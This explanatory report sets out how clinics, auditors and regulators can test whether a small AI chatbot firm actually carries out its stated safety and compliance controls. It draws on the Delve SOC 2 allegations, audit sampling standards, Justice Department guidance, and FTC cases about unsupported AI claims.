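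Delve still rejected the central accusation. It said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots, and that an attacker had become a customer under false pretences and stolen its data. According to WeMoral, it also said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports and opinions. Infinity Compliance reported that the startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and that Delve confirmed the two had parted ways.

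If somebody did steal the files, that matters legally but does not make their contents less reliable. Delve's account supports their authenticity, because Delve describes the spreadsheet as its own. Delve defends the use of policy templates as standard across the industry, but does not explain why 259 reports included the claim that no customer had left. Delve's concessions don't prove the allegations either, since a company losing its customers' trust might offer free audits whether or not the first ones were sound. The repeat audits could settle more than either side's account, provided the new auditors look at what each client's staff did.

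As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have made a finding against Delve, and no prosecutor appears to have charged it. People whose data was exposed in a breach at an AI recruiting company sued that company, and one of the lawsuits also names Delve and an AI software maker whose compliance Delve had certified, according to corrmag.pages.dev. The complaint is another allegation for the court to decide.

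In a case like this, a small AI company could be both a victim and a source of false assurance, because it may have paid for what it thought was an independent audit and then sent the report to its customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the certifications are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. If a founder cannot name anyone who tested her company's controls, she has reason to doubt the report.

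### Comparing five audits

American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a selection of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA, the profession's national body, told these reviewers how to look for audits that follow a template instead of the client's risks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* sets out the guidance and does not mention Delve. The journal had already published a warning about "fast and easy" audits in February, before DeepDelver's post.

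The AICPA tells reviewers that one audit file is often not enough to reveal the problem. Reviewers first ask how the firm uses compliance software, whether it finishes its audits in a reasonable time, and whether it adapts each audit to the client. If the answers suggest a higher risk, reviewers may select several SOC 2 audits, often about five, led by different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or tests suggest that the auditor did not think about the individual client.

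Five reports would be too few for the calculation about lost customers. If 20% of companies lose a customer in the period, five in a row will report no losses about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Reviewers can learn more from matters of judgement, such as which risks an auditor lists, because coincidences should be rarer there. Suppose an auditor working independently has a one in ten chance of listing exactly the same risks for a second client as for the first. The chance that four further clients all match the first is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The true chance would be higher for an audit firm that serves only small cloud-software companies, because their risks are similar. Identical sample sizes are weaker evidence, since auditors often take them from a standard table.

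Even a single implausible timeline can be informative. A Type II report covers a period, so an auditor cannot honestly finish one on three months of operation before the three months are over. The auditor also needs time to request and examine records and ask about anything odd. DeepDelver says a Delve salesperson promised that compliance would take a client ten hours of work instead of hundreds. But software can save a client time by collecting records automatically, so short hours for the client are less worrying than short hours for the auditor.

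If peer reviewers find that an audit firm has not followed professional standards, the firm may receive a poor report and have to change its quality management or let an outsider check its completed audits. The AICPA also planned, starting in June, to contact review teams before they examined firms with SOC 2 clients. These measures act on the auditor and may eventually make a small deployer's report more trustworthy, but a clinic that has to choose a chatbot this month cannot order a peer review or obtain four other clients' reports for comparison.

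Even a genuine SOC 2 report may not cover patient safety. Its subject is security, so a good auditor could confirm that the chatbot firm protects its passwords without asking who reads the flagged conversations. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Reviewers could compare the resulting reports in the same way, and for the same reason, once enough of them exist.

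### Signs in one firm's documents

A clinic that has only the chatbot firm's documents can still compare them with what it knows about the firm. The examples in the table are invented, and each has an innocent explanation that the clinic should consider before accusing anyone.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A control depends on a tool or role the firm lacks | A "clinical safety committee" reviews flags, but none of the twelve staff is a clinician | The firm pays outside clinicians |
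| The policy's date falls after the period it covers | A policy dated June describes reviews since January | Staff already did the reviews and wrote the habit down later |
| The records contain no exceptions | Six months of reviews include no late ones | The chatbot produced very few flags |
| Nobody has revised the policy | The text is unchanged after two changes of model | The policy is general, and a separate procedure has changed |
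| A result does not answer its control | The record of a safety test describes a password check | Someone pasted the wrong paragraph |

DeepDelver gives a real example of the first sign. A ready-made policy stated that the client managed its laptops through central software, but employees took screenshots of their own security settings. A reader without technical skill can ask which software the firm uses and which employee runs it. The firm's size also helps, since twelve people cannot plausibly staff a risk committee, an internal audit team and a round-the-clock security desk.

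The dates on a policy are easy to check, but anyone can type January at the top of a document written in June. The file's history or the email that first sent it to staff is better evidence. Archived web pages can also show when a firm made its claims. DeepDelver alleges that Delve let clients publish a full page of security measures before they had done any compliance work, and that the list was the same when they finished. If a web archive holds an old copy of such a page, a clinic could check whether the firm claimed every control on the day it opened its account.

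Whether a lack of exceptions is suspicious depends on how many events the record covers. The chatbot firm's software flags about a thousand conversations in half a year. If staff miss the deadline for 1% of them, the full log should contain about ten late reviews, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 23,000. An auditor who samples 25 of those reviews has a 78% chance of finding no late ones, so a clean sample is normal. A clean log of all thousand reviews is worth asking about. These figures assume that late reviews are independent of each other. They may cluster when the support lead is ill, which would make a perfect log somewhat less surprising. A clinic that rejects any firm with a late review will teach firms to alter their logs, and will then lose late reviews as one of the few useful signs in them.

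Agreement between a firm's documents may also mean very little. DeepDelver describes using Delve's AI tool to complete a customer's security questionnaire. The tool drew on the company's policies to answer about 70% of the questions, and DeepDelver says dozens of those answers were false because the policies were false. Delve cites the same 70% as evidence that its AI works. A customer who compared the questionnaire with the policies would have found that they agreed, because the answers came from the policies.

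The company got into trouble when a customer asked for the report of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company had claimed in its policies that one had taken place, but it had only run an automated scan. It lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. A clinic can likewise ask the chatbot firm for the questions and replies from its latest safety test. A dishonest firm can forge those too, but it has to invent details that someone could check.

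### Shared templates

Many honest small firms would show some of these signs. A founder who can't afford a lawyer may download the same policy as fifty competitors, change the name at the top and carry out every control in it. If a clinic searches the web for an unusual sentence from her policy, it will find the other fifty copies. The clinic will learn that she copied the text, but not whether anyone works through her review queue.

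Copied facts about a firm are harder to excuse than copied policy wording. Two chatbot firms can honestly share the sentence "staff review flagged conversations within one working day". They can't easily list the same ten risks in their risk assessments if one firm's chatbot books appointments and the other's discusses insulin, and they should never share board minutes. DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes, which clients could accept without holding the meeting. A clinic should therefore worry more about a standard record than a standard policy, because a record is supposed to describe what happened on a particular day, not just what the firm intends to do.

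A clinic with one document often cannot tell whether its contents are standard. Trade associations and large hospital groups can tell more easily because they receive documents from many suppliers. If they find copied risk assessments at ten suppliers, all ten need a closer look, but some may have good controls even though their consultant copied the paperwork.

### When a language model writes the policy

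The comparison worked on Delve's drafts partly because the copying was careless. The reports were missing the same words, and a correction to the template appeared in every later batch. A language model could cheaply reword each report and fit the description to the client's business. This would remove the repeated sentences and shared mistakes, though the controls might be no more real than before.

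Software that detects AI-written text would not solve this problem, because a careful founder may also use a model to write her policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 small deployers have paper-only policies, and that 27 of those 30 and 42 of the other 70 used a language model. A perfect detector would flag 69 firms, of which 27, or 39%, have paper-only policies. The clinic would have estimated 30% before the test, so it has learned little, and it now suspects 42 firms that do what they promise. A detector that makes mistakes would do worse. If the two kinds of firm used AI equally often, even a perfect detector would not help the clinic decide which firms to trust.

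Like copying a larger company's policy, drafting one with AI can create a false claim without any intent to deceive. If a founder asks for a complete safety policy, the model may add a claim of quarterly outside review because good policies often have one, and she may not notice it. Unlike a copied policy, the text names her product and looks as though somebody had thought about it.

If 259 reports all state that no customer left, wording each one differently does not make that any less improbable. Someone determined to deceive could tell the model to vary the facts as well, so that a fifth of the reports mention a departing customer and the deletion of its data. The comparison would then look normal. But each invented departure needs a customer, a date and a deletion, and the firm's invoices and its cloud provider's logs should show all three if the departure was real. Adding these details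 makes a false report more convincing, but it also gives an outsider more to check against records that the model did not write.

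## How do auditors test whether a control operates?

To test whether staff carry out a control, auditors first follow one case through the process, judge whether the control would work, and obtain a complete list of the occasions on which it should have operated. They then choose some of those occasions at random, look for evidence that the control operated each time, and decide what any failures mean. A clinic or a hired assessor could test the chatbot firm's reviews in the same way if the firm gave them access to its systems and staff.

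Three sets of rules describe how auditors should test controls. The PCAOB's standard on internal control applies to companies listed in the United States. *ISA 330* is one of the international standards that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and many countries adopt. Accountants who produce SOC 2 reports follow the AICPA's attestation standards, which cover subjects other than a company's accounts. None of these rules show that auditors always do what they require.

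The method transfers well to AI safety, because an auditor can check whether somebody reviewed every flagged conversation as easily as whether a manager approved every invoice. The auditor's expertise transfers less well, because an accountant needs a clinician's help to tell whether a reviewer handled a question about insulin properly.

### Following one conversation

The auditor usually starts with a walkthrough, following a single case from start to finish on the same screens and documents that the staff use. Suppose the case is a conversation in which a patient asked the chatbot whether to double her insulin. The auditor finds the chat in the firm's database, the flag the software attached to it, its entry in the review queue, the record of when the support lead opened it, and the support lead's message to the clinic.

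At each step, the auditor asks the staff what they think the policy requires them to do. The PCAOB recommends probing questions that go beyond the single case. For example, asking "Who does this when you're on holiday?" might reveal that nobody opened the queue for two weeks in August.

The walkthrough mainly tests the control's design, which here has a weakness. A conversation that the software flags at six on a Friday evening can wait until the end of Monday without breaking the firm's promise, and by then the patient may have taken the insulin. The auditor should report that weakness even if every review in the year was on time.

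Tracing one example has also shown him that the control exists. The PCAOB accepts that a walkthrough can be enough evidence of operation if the risk is low. A missed question about insulin could put a patient in hospital, so here he needs evidence about the rest of the year.

### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with invented examples from the chatbot firm.

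| Test | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the support lead whether she reads every flagged conversation | She may be mistaken, or may give the answer the founder wants |
| Observation | Watches her work through the queue one morning | She may take more care while he is there |
| Inspection | Reads the log entries and her messages to clinics | She may have clicked "reviewed" without reading |
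| Re-performance | Reads the same conversations with a nurse, decides what each one needed, and compares the results | The result does not show when the original review took place |

The best test depends on the claim. An auditor can use re-performance to check whether the support lead made the right decision, but needs the log to check whether she made it within a working day.

Asking alone is not enough, because a founder can say "yes" whether or not staff do the reviews. *ISA 330* requires auditors to combine inquiry with other procedures, and to find out how staff applied the control during the period, how consistently, and who applied it. The PCAOB makes one small exception for auditors who have already tested most of the year. If the remaining risk is low, asking whether anything has changed may be enough to cover the last few weeks.

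An answer is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. *The ISA for LCE* (2023), the IAASB's standard for smaller companies, or "less complex entities", states that inquiry can reveal an error but ordinarily cannot establish that there are none. If the support lead says she stopped the reviews in March, the auditor needs little more evidence. The PCAOB likewise accepts less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works.

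According to the IAASB, records are generally more reliable if they come from an independent source, if the auditor obtains them directly, and if they are originals. A log the auditor exports from the firm's system is therefore better evidence than a screenshot the founder emails.

### Where the list comes from

If a system flags about forty conversations a week, the auditor needs a list of all the conversations flagged that year, about 2,080, and the list has to come from that system.

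Suppose the staff reviewed only 1,500 of the flagged conversations. When the auditor asks for the year's reviews, the founder sends a spreadsheet of those 1,500. Every conversation on it has a reviewer and a time, so the auditor will find nothing wrong however many he checks, even though staff never read 28% of the flagged conversations. The founder may not have meant to deceive him, since a list of completed reviews leaves out the missed ones.

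An auditor can find missed reviews by starting from the flags and looking for a review of each. To find invented reviews, the auditor can start from the logged reviews and look for the original conversation behind each one. An auditor who suspects that somebody added fake reviews to the log should do both.

The IAASB tells auditors to obtain evidence, where necessary, that information from the company is accurate and complete. At the chatbot firm, the auditor could watch an engineer run the export and check that the dates cover the whole year and that no filter removes open cases. If the system numbers its flags, he can look for gaps. A jump from 1,204 to 1,231 means 26 records are missing. He could also ask a clinic for a few worrying conversations from its own files and see whether they appear on the list.

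Even a complete list of flags is misleading if the flagging software stopped working. If it failed for three weeks in May, the list would contain no flags from those weeks and therefore no missed reviews. The IAASB has auditors consider whether a control depends on another control and, if so, whether they need evidence about both. A simple check is to count the flags in each week and ask about any week with unusually few.

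These steps catch mistakes and lazy deception, but a founder with full access to the database could alter the flags. The IAASB lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise, so an ordinary audit may well miss a careful forgery.

### How many reviews to check

The auditor can't read all 2,080 conversations at a reasonable cost, so he numbers them and has a computer pick a random sample. He doesn't let the founder choose, because a founder who picks the cases will pick good ones.

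Suppose a share *p* of the year's reviews were late or missing. Each randomly chosen review is then on time with probability 1 − *p*, and a sample of *n* reviews are all on time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the failure rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no exceptions would occur less than one time in twenty. The limit rises if the sample contains an exception, and the last column of the table is calculated for one exception.

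| Reviews examined | Upper limit with no exceptions | Upper limit with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

If an auditor samples 25 of the 2,080 reviews and finds none missed, staff could still have missed about 235 overall. With a clean sample of 59, that number falls to about 100. To halve the number, the auditor has to roughly double the sample.

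The formula assumes a very large list of conversations, whatever the list's actual length. For a list of 2,080, the true limits are only slightly lower than the formula gives. The chatbot firm therefore needs about the same sample as a company with 200,000 flags a year, so small deployers have almost as much sampling work as large ones.

Random samples can also miss a short lapse. If nobody opened the queue during the support lead's two-week holiday, staff missed about 80 reviews, and a random sample of 25 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. The IAASB allows auditors to select specific items, so the auditor could look at every flag from the holiday, the week of a product launch and the days after a reviewer left. The auditor should report those results separately, because the formula works only for items chosen at random.

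### Late and missing reviews

If the auditor examines 59 reviews and finds that one was late, he first has to find out why. If the clinic's phone line was down and the support lead kept trying, he learns little from the exception about the rest of the year. If she had been told to work on sales that week, he should expect more late reviews around the same date. A review that somebody entered afterwards with a false time is worse than several late reviews recorded honestly, because it casts doubt on the whole log. If he can't find a record of a review at all, he should count it as an exception, since otherwise the firm could improve its results by losing records.

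The IAASB then leaves the auditor to decide whether to keep relying on the control, test more, or address the risk in some other way. Suppose the auditor decided at the outset to accept a failure rate of up to 5%. To conclude that the rate is within that limit, the auditor needs a sample of 59 reviews if all were on time, or 93 if exactly one was not. The auditor should settle this rule before starting, because adding reviews until the result looks acceptable makes the test too easy to pass.

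The firm promised to review "every" flagged conversation, so one late review breaks the promise, even if an auditor would still call the control effective. A clinic should therefore read the auditor's exceptions as well as the conclusion. The firm might do better to promise a figure it can meet.

### A test that ran four times

If the firm's records for the year contain four pre-release safety tests, the auditor should first check the version history for changes that nobody tested, then examine all four tests. For each one, he checks the date, which questions the chatbot failed, and what the firm did about the failures. He might also re-perform a test by putting the same questions to the old version, if the model provider still offers that model. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a few different replies would not prove that somebody made up the results.

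If all four tests took place on time, the auditor knows, with no sampling error, that the firm kept this promise for the whole year, but knows much less about the next release. Treating the four tests as a random sample of the firm's behavior gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 53% on its failure rate. Even that limit assumes that nothing important will change, when the engineer who ran all four tests may already have left. At four changes a year, the firm would need almost fifteen years of perfect testing to lower the limit to 5%.

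A clinic that relies on this control would learn more by asking for the test results each time the firm changes the chatbot. An auditor can then check each year that the firm sent results for every change.

### Type I and Type II reports

An accountant can produce a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers a single date, largely through walkthroughs. A Type II report covers a period, often between three and twelve months, so the accountant also needs the full lists and samples.

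If the chatbot firm opened its review queue on Monday and the Type I report is dated Wednesday, the firm could receive a favourable opinion after only three days of reviews. The report would be accurate, but it would not show a clinic that the firm does the reviews routinely. A Type I report is most useful for a new firm that has no history to test.

A Type II report is better evidence, but the length of the period it covers matters. Three months would include about 520 flags and perhaps one pre-release test. The report also doesn't cover anything after the period ends, so a clinic that receives last year's report in June should ask what has changed since December.

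A clinic can learn more from a Type II report's list of tests and results than from the opinion at the front. If the only test of a control was to ask the manager, the evidence is weak. Reports often exclude the controls of the company's suppliers, such as the model provider, and list tasks that customers must do themselves, so the clinic should check for both. The list of tests is useful only if the accountant did them, and DeepDelver alleges that this did not happen for Delve's clients.

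Under the attestation standards behind SOC 2, an accountant can also examine claims about matters other than security, if there are suitable criteria to measure them against. The claim must be specific enough that records could show it to be false, as with "Staff review every flagged conversation within one working day" but not "We take patient safety seriously."

### One person with several jobs

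Auditors developed much of this procedure for companies with separate departments and formal records. The IAASB wrote a separate standard, *The ISA for LCE*, after complaints that its full standards were too long and complex for small audits. According to the IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2023), a typical company covered by the standard has few reporting lines and a management team of perhaps five people or fewer. In countries that adopt it, the standard applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. The first full-year audits are only now due, so there is little experience of how well it works. The standard covers accounts, not safety controls, but small firms pose the same difficulties in both.

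One difficulty is that in a small company the same person may do the work and check it. In a large company, one employee would review the flags and another would confirm the review. The PCAOB accepts that a small company may not have enough staff for this and may use a different control, which the auditor must assess. For example, the founder could reread five closed conversations each week, or the software could alert the clinic to any flag still open after a day. The alert is probably more dependable, because a busy founder may skip the rereading.

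The founder can also override any control, and auditors must treat that possibility as a significant risk in every audit. When auditing accounts, they look at the controls over journal entries, the bookkeeping adjustments an owner could use to change the figures. The IAASB does not regard control by one person as a failure in itself, since an owner who approves everything may catch an employee's fraud.

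The chatbot firm's equivalent is the setting that determines which conversations the software flags. If the founder makes it less sensitive before a busy month, the software will flag fewer conversations and the staff will review them all on time. The auditor should therefore ask for the setting's change history and speak to the support lead without the founder present. The IAASB also requires some unpredictability in the audit and gives unannounced visits as one example.

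A control is easier to test if it leaves informal records than if it leaves none. A message in the staff chat that reads "called the clinic about the insulin patient, 9:40" may be better evidence than a form, because the support lead wrote it to get her work done. If she reads every conversation but records nothing, the auditor can watch her today but cannot establish what she did in the spring. He should report that he could not test the earlier months, not that she did nothing.

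Some controls may have had no occasion to operate. Suppose the firm also promises to warn every clinic within an hour if it discovers that the chatbot has given dangerous advice. If it discovered no such advice all year, the auditor can ask the staff to rehearse the plan but should not call it effective. The auditor should also check complaints from clinics before accepting that there was nothing to discover. The IAASB similarly warns financial auditors that finding no errors in the figures is not evidence that the controls over them work.

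Small firms also change quickly when one employee leaves. The IAASB lets auditors rely on tests from earlier years and repeat them only at every third audit if nothing significant has changed and the control doesn't address a significant risk. That interval would be too long for the chatbot firm's reviews, which may depend on one person.

### Does the auditor end up trusting the manager?

Audit regulators had doubts about the small-company standard while the IAASB was drafting it. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) argued in its *Comment on the IAASB Proposed International Standard on Auditing* (2022) that the draft gave auditors too little guidance and would lower the quality of their work. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, supported the project overall but warned in its *Comments on the Proposed International Standard on Auditing* (2022) that some users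 would see two classes of audit with different levels of assurance. The IAASB defined the standard's scope more precisely and added guidance, including on sampling. According to its staff, 17 of its 18 members voted for the final version.

The draft required auditors to evaluate how a company assesses its risks and monitors its own controls. One change in the final version lets them ask about both instead, because the IAASB thought inquiry could achieve the relevant outcomes in a small company. This invites the objection that auditors will rely on management's word, since in a company run by its owner, it can mean asking the owner to judge her own oversight.

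Under the standard, auditors use answers to their questions to understand the company and plan their work, but they need other evidence before they conclude that a control operated. For certain important controls, the IAASB also requires auditors to do more than ask questions when they check whether the control is well designed and in place. Managers must sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information, but the letter is never sufficient evidence on its own. An auditor who doubts the managers' honesty enough to consider the letter's main statements unreliable must decline to give an opinion.

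The standard also allows auditors to skip most tests of controls. If a company has few controls or few records of them, auditors can test the figures directly, for example by comparing recorded sales with bank deposits. This makes the IAASB's approach reasonable for accounts, because the bank's records do not depend on the owner's word.

The chatbot firm has no independent record of its reviews comparable to a bank statement. An auditor could read a sample of conversations and judge whether any patient was left in danger, which might matter more to a clinic than the review log, but this would not show whether anyone does the reviews. The objection is therefore stronger for safety controls than for accounts, particularly for monitoring, because a control that depends on one busy employee can lapse without anyone noticing.

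The full international standards may soon cover controls more extensively. The IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards in August, and its project summary includes broadening the scope of tests of controls. According to New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), the proposals would also end the rule that auditors must test every material group of figures directly, whatever the risk. The *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for late 2027. The first update of the small-company standard is due about six months earlier, so it may not include the changes.

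When an auditor of the chatbot firm asks the founder how she would know if the reviews stopped, he can also ask her to show him the last review that staff missed and explain how she found out and what she did about it. A founder who watches the queue should be able to find an example among 2,080 flags, or explain why there isn't one.

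## What do regulators and prosecutors look for?

Auditors depend on a firm's cooperation, but regulators and prosecutors can compel it to hand over records and answer questions. They usually get involved after something has gone wrong. Some have published the questions they ask about a compliance programme, meaning the policies, people and checks a company uses to try to obey the law. Their cases also show what kinds of evidence have discredited claims about AI.

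### Three questions from the US Justice Department

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is a guide for prosecutors who must decide whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and what to demand of it afterwards. The department last revised the guide in September 2024 and supplemented it with a memo on AI in December 2026. Prosecutors start from three questions:

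1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does it have the resources and authority to function effectively?
3. Does it work in practice?

The first and third resemble an auditor's tests of design and operation. The second concerns the reasons a control might fail. Here the department tells prosecutors to find out whether a company has a "paper program" or one it has implemented, funded and kept up to date. They can ask whether compliance staff have other duties, whether managers ever refused their requests for money, and whether their concerns ever stopped a deal. They can also compare the technology a company uses to find customers with what it uses to catch problems. According to Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, the head of the department's Criminal Division said in October that boards and senior executives must approve ample resources for compliance.

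These questions suit the chatbot firm well. If the support lead emailed the founder in the spring to ask for a second reviewer and the founder refused, that exchange may explain the missed reviews in May better than anything in the policy.

Under the third question, one failure does not prove that a programme was useless. If the programme caught the misconduct in time for the company to correct and report it, the department treats it as probably working. Prosecutors assess the programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide whether to charge. A founder who restarts the reviews after investigators call can earn credit for that, but the months when nobody opened the queue still count against her.

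The guide also covers AI. Prosecutors may ask whether the company has assessed the technology's risks, has trained employees to use it, and monitors whether it works as intended. They may also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI, and how quickly it can detect and correct an AI decision that conflicts with its values. Those last two questions would be hard to answer from a template. To answer the last one, the chatbot firm would need the date of a bad reply and the date someone fixed the cause.

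The department says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula, so no set of documents guarantees a pass. It wrote them for criminal investigations, and failing to read flagged conversations is not normally a crime. A prosecutor will therefore probably never ask a twelve-person firm these questions, but a clinic can ask the firm the same ones.

### A record of what the AI did

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance on companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence". The guidance creates no new legal obligations. It directs prosecutors to ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*.

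The memo's example of *zero data retention* matters to small deployers. Under this arrangement, a model provider does not store prompts or replies, with some exceptions. A firm that handles patients' messages has a good privacy reason to choose this, but it gives up one of the few records it cannot edit. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. The chatbot firm could meet both points by storing conversations in its own secured database for a fixed period. If neither the firm nor the provider keeps them, nobody can check the dosage claim against what patients read.

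The department also warns that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves establish effectiveness (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The firm's dosage claim may rest on a single line in the prompt telling the model not to give dosage advice. A prosecutor following the memo would want to know who had checked the model's replies since that line was added.

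### What a small firm may do informally

In the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they fine a convicted organisation, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) expects small organisations to show the same commitment to obeying the law as large ones, but with less formality and fewer resources. According to LRN, a company that sells compliance training, the people in charge may, for example, run the programme themselves, train employees in informal staff meetings, and check compliance through regular "walk-arounds".

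The founder of the chatbot firm could therefore explain the review rule at a Monday meeting and sit with the support lead every Friday to see whether the lead follows it, without needing a committee or manual. It is harder for the founder to prove a year later that she did this. A dated calendar note such as "two flags still open from Wednesday" takes a few seconds to write, and a checker could compare it with the queue.

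The guidelines are stricter when the people in charge took part in the offence. According to a paper published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, an organisation with fewer than 200 employees is then presumed to have had no effective programme unless it can show otherwise. In a firm of twelve, the founder is involved in most important decisions, so this presumption would often apply.

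Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, published guidance on evaluating compliance programmes in 2020 and revised it in November 2025. Its prosecutors also distinguish an effective programme from a paper exercise, and they consider the programme's past and present state. A company accused of failing to prevent bribery can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures. The government's guidance on that defence allows a small business to explain its policy to staff in oral briefings.

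Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment contractor with about thirty employees, relied on the defence in 2018, but a jury rejected it. The company argued that it needed no elaborate controls because everyone worked in one open-plan office and knew not to pay bribes. It had general policies on honesty and required more than one person to approve payments, but it had little evidence that anyone had talked to staff about bribery. Juries give no reasons, so nobody knows which gap mattered most. Skansen was convicted even though it was small and had reported the bribery itself.

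### When regulators tested claims about AI

Many US cases about AI claims rest on ordinary consumer protection law, which has no exemption for small companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a company that lacked a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product when it made the claim. The FTC would therefore not have to prove that the chatbot gave dosage advice. It could ask what tests the firm had done before writing that the chatbot "never" gives it.

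The companies in the table settled the FTC and Texas cases without a court deciding whether the allegations were true. The charges against Nate's founder are also allegations.

| Company and case | Claim or safeguard | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, pharmacy chain (FTC, 2023) | Quality standards for photographs in its facial recognition system | Staff regularly added poor images; thousands of false matches | Five-year ban on facial recognition for security; deletion of images and of algorithms built from them |
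| DoNotPay, legal chatbot (FTC, 2024) | A "robot lawyer" that could replace a human one | No test of whether its output matched a lawyer's | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Pieces Technologies, medical summaries (Texas attorney general, 2024) | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries | The state's investigation concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate | No fine; five years of duties to disclose how it measures accuracy |
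| Evolv, weapons scanners (FTC, 2024) | Scanners that detect weapons and ignore harmless items | A scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a school stabbing | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98% accuracy | Independent testing found 53% on general text | No fine; duties to keep evidence for claims and notify customers |
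| Nate, shopping app (federal prosecutors, 2025) | AI that completes purchases without human help | Contractors did the work by hand; the true automation rate was effectively zero | Founder charged with fraud |

Rite Aid's case is the closest to a paper-only policy. The chain bought facial recognition software from outside vendors and used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to warn staff when a suspected shoplifter walked in. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not enforce its own image standards, did not test the software's accuracy before using it, trained staff poorly, and did not track how often the warnings were wrong. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the technology was a pilot in a limited number of stores.

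In one five-day period, Rite Aid's software issued more than 900 warnings about a single person in over 130 stores, including stores in New York and Los Angeles. Nobody can visit that many stores in five days, so anyone who had read the warnings would have seen the fault. A clinic could check a supplier's log for similarly impossible results without knowing anything about AI. However, Rite Aid was a very large employer, so its case offers little evidence of what happens when a deployer has too few people to read the log.

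Workado's accuracy figure was unreliable because of the material chosen for testing. According to the FTC, the model behind the detector had learned to classify academic writing, but customers submitted text of every kind. An accuracy of 53% is little better than guessing if half of the texts are AI-written. A clinic should therefore ask what the chatbot firm tested as well as how well the chatbot scored, because safety tests about coughs and appointments don't show how it handles questions about insulin.

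Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, so it resembles the chatbot firm more than the others do. It claimed that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contained a severe "hallucination" (a serious false statement invented by the model). By the auditor's formula, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error to support that figure at the 95% level. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Software could do much of the checking, but the company would then need evidence that this software catches severe errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and Texas did not publish a corrected rate, so the case does not show how often the product erred.

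In Nate's case, prosecutors say the evidence was in the company's own operating data. The founder allegedly told investors that the app rarely needed people, while limiting employees' access to its automation figures. An investor who asked for those figures might have learned more than one who watched a demonstration.

The civil remedies for the smaller companies were light. Workado and Pieces paid no fine. The FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deceptive claim, although it can seek large penalties if a company later breaks the order. Except for Rite Aid's, these cases concern what a product could do. None of the smaller companies faced a case over a promised routine such as daily review, which outsiders cannot test by using the product.

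### Signs that recur

The prosecutors' questions and the cases point to many of the same weaknesses. The last column lists questions a clinic could ask the chatbot firm.

| Sign | Where it appears | What a clinic could ask |
|---|---|---|
| No named person has time for the task | Justice Department's questions about compliance staff with other duties | Who reviews the flags, and what else did she have to do last Tuesday? |
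| No budget | Justice Department's questions about funding and refused requests | What did the last round of safety testing cost? |
| No training records | Justice Department's questions about training; Rite Aid | Who taught the newest reviewer, and when? |
| No recorded failure or correction | Rite Aid, which did not track false matches | What was the last mistake, and what changed afterwards? |
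| No test behind a stated number | DoNotPay's and Workado's claims; doubts about Pieces's figures | How many cases did the firm test, and who chose them? |
| Unanswered complaints | Justice Department's questions about handling reports | What did the last three complaints say, and how did the firm reply? |
| Staff cannot describe the policy | Justice Department's question about whether employees know the programme | What does the reviewer do when a patient asks about insulin? |

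These checks do not deserve equal weight. If no test supports a claim about accuracy, the clinic can reject the number at once. The lack of a budget means much less in a firm of twelve, where the support lead's salary covers the reviews and nobody records their cost separately. Training records are also a weak guide if the new reviewer learned by sitting next to the old one for a week. The question about insulin is probably the most useful, provided the clinic asks the reviewer while the founder is out of the room. A reviewer who handles such conversations every week can answer without the rehearsal a founder might need.

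An empty complaints file can mean that nobody complained or that complaints didn't get through. New York City's helpline, for example, failed to pass on most of the test complaints about hiring tools. The clinic should first find out how a patient would complain.

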